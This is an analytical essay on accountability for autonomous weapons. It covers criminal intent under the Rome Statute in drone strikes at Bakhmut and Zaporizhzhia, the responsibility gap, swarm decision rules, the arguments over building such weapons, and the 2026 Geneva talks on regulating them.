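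In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten autonomous Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. On who intended the deaths, Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." They did, but choosing a category doesn't rule out an intention to kill. Someone who throws a grenade into a crowded room intends to kill the people in it without having picked any of them. The drones' maker said of the area they attacked, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Whoever launched the drones with that expectation intended to kill any soldiers who were there.

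The drone's target category at Zaporizhzhia was a kind of tank, so the deaths may have been a side effect, depending on the purpose of the attack. If it was meant to deprive Ukraine of fuel, the operators would have had the same reason to launch the drone at an empty petrol station. If it was meant to frighten people away from petrol stations, deaths may have been part of the plan. Investigators can't determine the purpose from the drone's code, because the same software would serve either one. They would need the orders, or a record of whether drones were launched more often when petrol stations were busy.

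### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for every crime unless a rule provides otherwise. Under the article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. This corresponds roughly to purpose and knowledge, the two highest grades of intent in the Model Penal Code. Article 30 doesn't mention recklessness.

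Judges have disagreed about whether recklessness can be enough. In 2007, early in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, judges of the International Criminal Court thought that accepting a known risk could sometimes count as intent. Other judges of the court rejected this in 2009 in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, reasoning that being aware that something *will* happen is more than being aware that it may. Supporters of a lower standard can cite the words "unless otherwise provided" in the court's statute, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which accepted recklessness when it convicted a Bosnian Serb general of attacks on civilians in Sarajevo.

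The court could hear a case about Zaporizhzhia because Ukraine is a member, even though Russia is not. A prosecutor would have at least three possible charges.

| War crime | What the attacker must have intended or known | How it applies to Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians | Meant to direct the attack at civilians | Hard to prove if the operators were only after the tanks |
| Attacking a civilian object | Meant to direct the attack at something that was not a military target | Easier, because people chose the petrol station, unless it was a military target or they believed that it was |
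| Causing excessive civilian harm | Knew that the attack would cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with its military advantage | Depends on what the operators expected to happen at a petrol station in a city |

The second charge doesn't require anyone to have intended the deaths, and the software's part in the attack makes little difference to it. A court would need to know what people believed about the petrol station when they set it as the destination. That is an ordinary question about human intent, though the people who could answer it are presumably in Russia.

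Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires human intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a drone kills someone in a way nobody could foresee while nobody can observe it. This seems right for deaths that are unforeseeable. But anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city can foresee that people may die, even if they can't foresee that the drone will hit the building next door.

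Foreseeing that people may die still falls short of knowing that they will. Suppose that each drone of this kind has an independent 5% chance of killing a civilian. A commander who sends one is taking a risk. If she sends 60 over a month, the probability that at least one of them kills a civilian is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

She is then close to certain that civilians will die during the month, although she can't say that of any particular launch. If a court considers each launch separately, it finds only sixty risks. Meduza reports that Russia launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, so a prosecutor there might have reason to ask judges to consider the whole campaign.

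### The responsibility gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed when a truly autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. He reasoned that the programmers could not have predicted what the weapon would do after learning from experience, the commander did not control its choice of target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be answerable for its deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. People now call this problem the responsibility gap, or the accountability gap.

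The size of the responsibility gap depends on what "responsible" means. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. The first is causal: a drone is responsible for killing someone in the way that a typhoon is responsible for knocking down trees. The second comes with a role. Parents are responsible for feeding their children, and a commander is responsible for answering for the weapons she uses. The third is moral responsibility, which makes praise and blame appropriate, and Sparrow's gap concerns blame of this kind.

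One reply is that war has always worked this way. Soldiers kill for their country's ends, not their own, and people already divide the responsibility among soldiers, commanders and governments, who would answer for autonomous weapons too. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as the latest in a long history of weapons, from artillery to precision missiles, that put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and holds that this doesn't alter the moral structure of war. But a gunner who fires a shell at a crossroads knows where it should land, whereas the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A landmine is a closer comparison, because the soldiers who mine a footpath don't choose who will step on it, yet nobody thinks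 this frees them from blame.

The landmine example suggests an answer to Sparrow. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will do knows, or should know, that she can't, so she can be morally responsible for taking the risk of using it. This answer is weaker if the weapon did well in thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody could have expected, but when a human-operated weapon kills someone in that way, people usually call the death an accident.

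The gap is harder to close in criminal law, because a commander blamed for taking a risk is blamed for recklessness, which judges may read Article 30 to exclude. The commander could then be morally responsible for civilian deaths without having committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. Command responsibility, which can make commanders guilty for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, doesn't obviously help either, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, will always leave such gaps. Legislators could close much of this one by making it a crime to launch an attack while recklessly disregarding the danger to civilians.

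A state can be responsible for a drone strike even if no guilty individual is found. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that states remain responsible for their unlawful acts when they use autonomous weapons. Ukraine could therefore demand compensation from Russia for an unlawful strike without knowing who programmed the drone, though it might struggle to collect it.

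### How a swarm decides

Ukraine smuggled about 100 small drones close to Russian airbases and launched them together on 1 June 2025. Oktenli notes that each drone reportedly had its own pilot, so in principle an investigator could ask a particular person about each strike. That becomes harder when drones decide together. Oktenli compares three ways of combining their decisions.

| How the swarm decides | How easily an investigator can say who is responsible |
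|---|---|
| A small group attacks only when every drone's own conditions for attacking are met | Fairly easily, because each human confirmation is on record |
| A large group succeeds if enough drones reach their targets | With difficulty, because no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful |
| One drone leads and the others follow | Easily in principle, but the person who set up the leader must have understood what the followers would do |

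How a swarm decides to attack also affects how often it attacks the wrong target. Suppose each of five drones has a 10% chance of mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one. If the leader decides alone, the chance of a wrongful attack is 1 in 10. If all five have to agree and their errors are independent, the chance is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. But drones running the same software and looking at the same lorry will tend to make the same mistake. If they always do, the chance is 1 in 10 even when all five have to agree. A commander who knew that the drones shared software could not honestly claim to have relied on the smaller figure.

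In each case, engineers and commanders fix the rule before the swarm takes off. Oktenli therefore wants lawyers to examine it during the review that states must already carry out on new weapons. The reviewer should be able to identify where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation, because a commander can't identify a human decision after a strike if the system never required one.

He also wants records that nobody can alter, showing when the sensors disagreed, what probability the system assigned to its identification and whether that probability fluctuated. These records would help investigators a great deal, but could still mislead them. If an enemy spent weeks feeding the swarm false information about its surroundings, the records would look normal.

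Oktenli thinks existing law is adequate if states apply it early enough. Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees, partly because humanitarian law treats each attack as a single decision, while a swarm's decisions don't happen in any one place. He wants a treaty with enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the systems. Oktenli's review would be quicker to introduce, but states review their own weapons, and states eager to use a swarm have little reason to find fault with it.

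### Whether to build them

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that they would protect soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Evacuating wounded soldiers takes one to three days, and frontline units are at only 50% to 60% of full strength. A government that could take people out of such danger would need a good reason not to.

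Remote control can do some of this without autonomy. In one of the article's examples, people in safe locations controlled robots that held frontline positions for 45 days. Ukraine similarly plans, in the near term, to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. The case for letting software choose targets depends more on the speed and number of attacks, and on jamming, which can cut the link to an operator at any distance.

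The Cipher Brief article also questions how much human approval is worth when there are more targets than an operator can review. If software proposes 300 targets in an hour, the operator has 12 seconds for each. An operator who approves them all does little to protect civilians but will probably be blamed for any mistake. A defender of autonomy can say that removing the operator would at least be honest. A critic can reply that the army could give the operator fewer targets instead, though slowing down may mean losing more of its own soldiers.

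Defenders also argue that machines could choose targets more accurately than people do. Zárdai accepts that machines don't get tired, frightened or moody. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued in favour of using autonomous weapons, and Bo replies that the claim of unprecedented accuracy rests on a flawed comparison between humans and machines. One strike can't show which is more accurate, because a useful comparison would need error rates for people and machines attacking similar targets in similar conditions. Armies at war rarely publish those rates.

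Zárdai would prohibit weapons that select and kill people without further human approval, even if they were accurate. He argues that making moral judgements in the way that people do, and taking responsibility, require capacities very like a human being's, such as having values and reflecting on them, feeling empathy, and understanding that one has something to lose by dying. In his view, nobody should let a machine without these capacities decide whom to kill, and it would be cruel to create a machine that has them just to kill and be killed in a war.

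Zárdai illustrates the first part with an American patrol in Afghanistan. Villagers sent out a child to look after the livestock and see where the soldiers were. The soldiers expected an ambush and could have treated her as a combatant, since she was gathering information that endangered them, but they didn't shoot. He thinks they probably held back out of compassion, because the laws of war do not absolutely forbid killing a child in such a situation and soldiers have sometimes done so.

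An engineer could program a drone never to fire at a child, which would have produced the same result without compassion, but such a rule only covers cases that someone has thought of in advance. Compassion may also restrain soldiers in cases that nobody has listed, though fear and anger, which a machine lacks, can have the opposite effect. The example shows that moral feeling can save a life that the law leaves unprotected, but not that soldiers with such feelings kill fewer civilians overall.

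The second part depends on Zárdai's explicit assumption that a machine with all the other capacities for moral responsibility would also be conscious. Without consciousness, a machine could perhaps make moral judgements without suffering, so sending it to war might not be cruel, and the two parts would no longer cover every possibility. Zárdai doesn't object to automation if a person confirms the target, or if the army makes sure that the weapon can't injure non-combatants or allies. He would accept a drone that attacks warships far out at sea after a human operator confirms the target, but not the one sent to Zaporizhzhia.

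### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not decided whether the rules should be legally binding. The treaty's members met in Geneva in November for a Review Conference that was supposed to decide what to do next.

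The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed beginning negotiations but failed, and some observers now want talks outside this framework.

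The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. The drone sent to Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for tanks, so the first ban might not have covered it. The second might have, depending on how well its operators could predict what it would do in a city. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the experts' report because its rules on human control would do little once a drone has lost contact, when only what people did before the launch can count.

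In these talks, many countries want a rule requiring "meaningful human control". *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) describes how the United States opposed the phrase as ambiguous and argued that machines should be judged by whether they help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That standard would rule out a drone that regularly ignored its orders, but it would do less to protect people near a target. If the drone at Zaporizhzhia had got round the building and blown up the propane tanks, it would have done what its operators intended, and it might have killed more people. Existing law on protecting civilians would still apply, but a rule based on operators' intentions would add nothing to it in that case.
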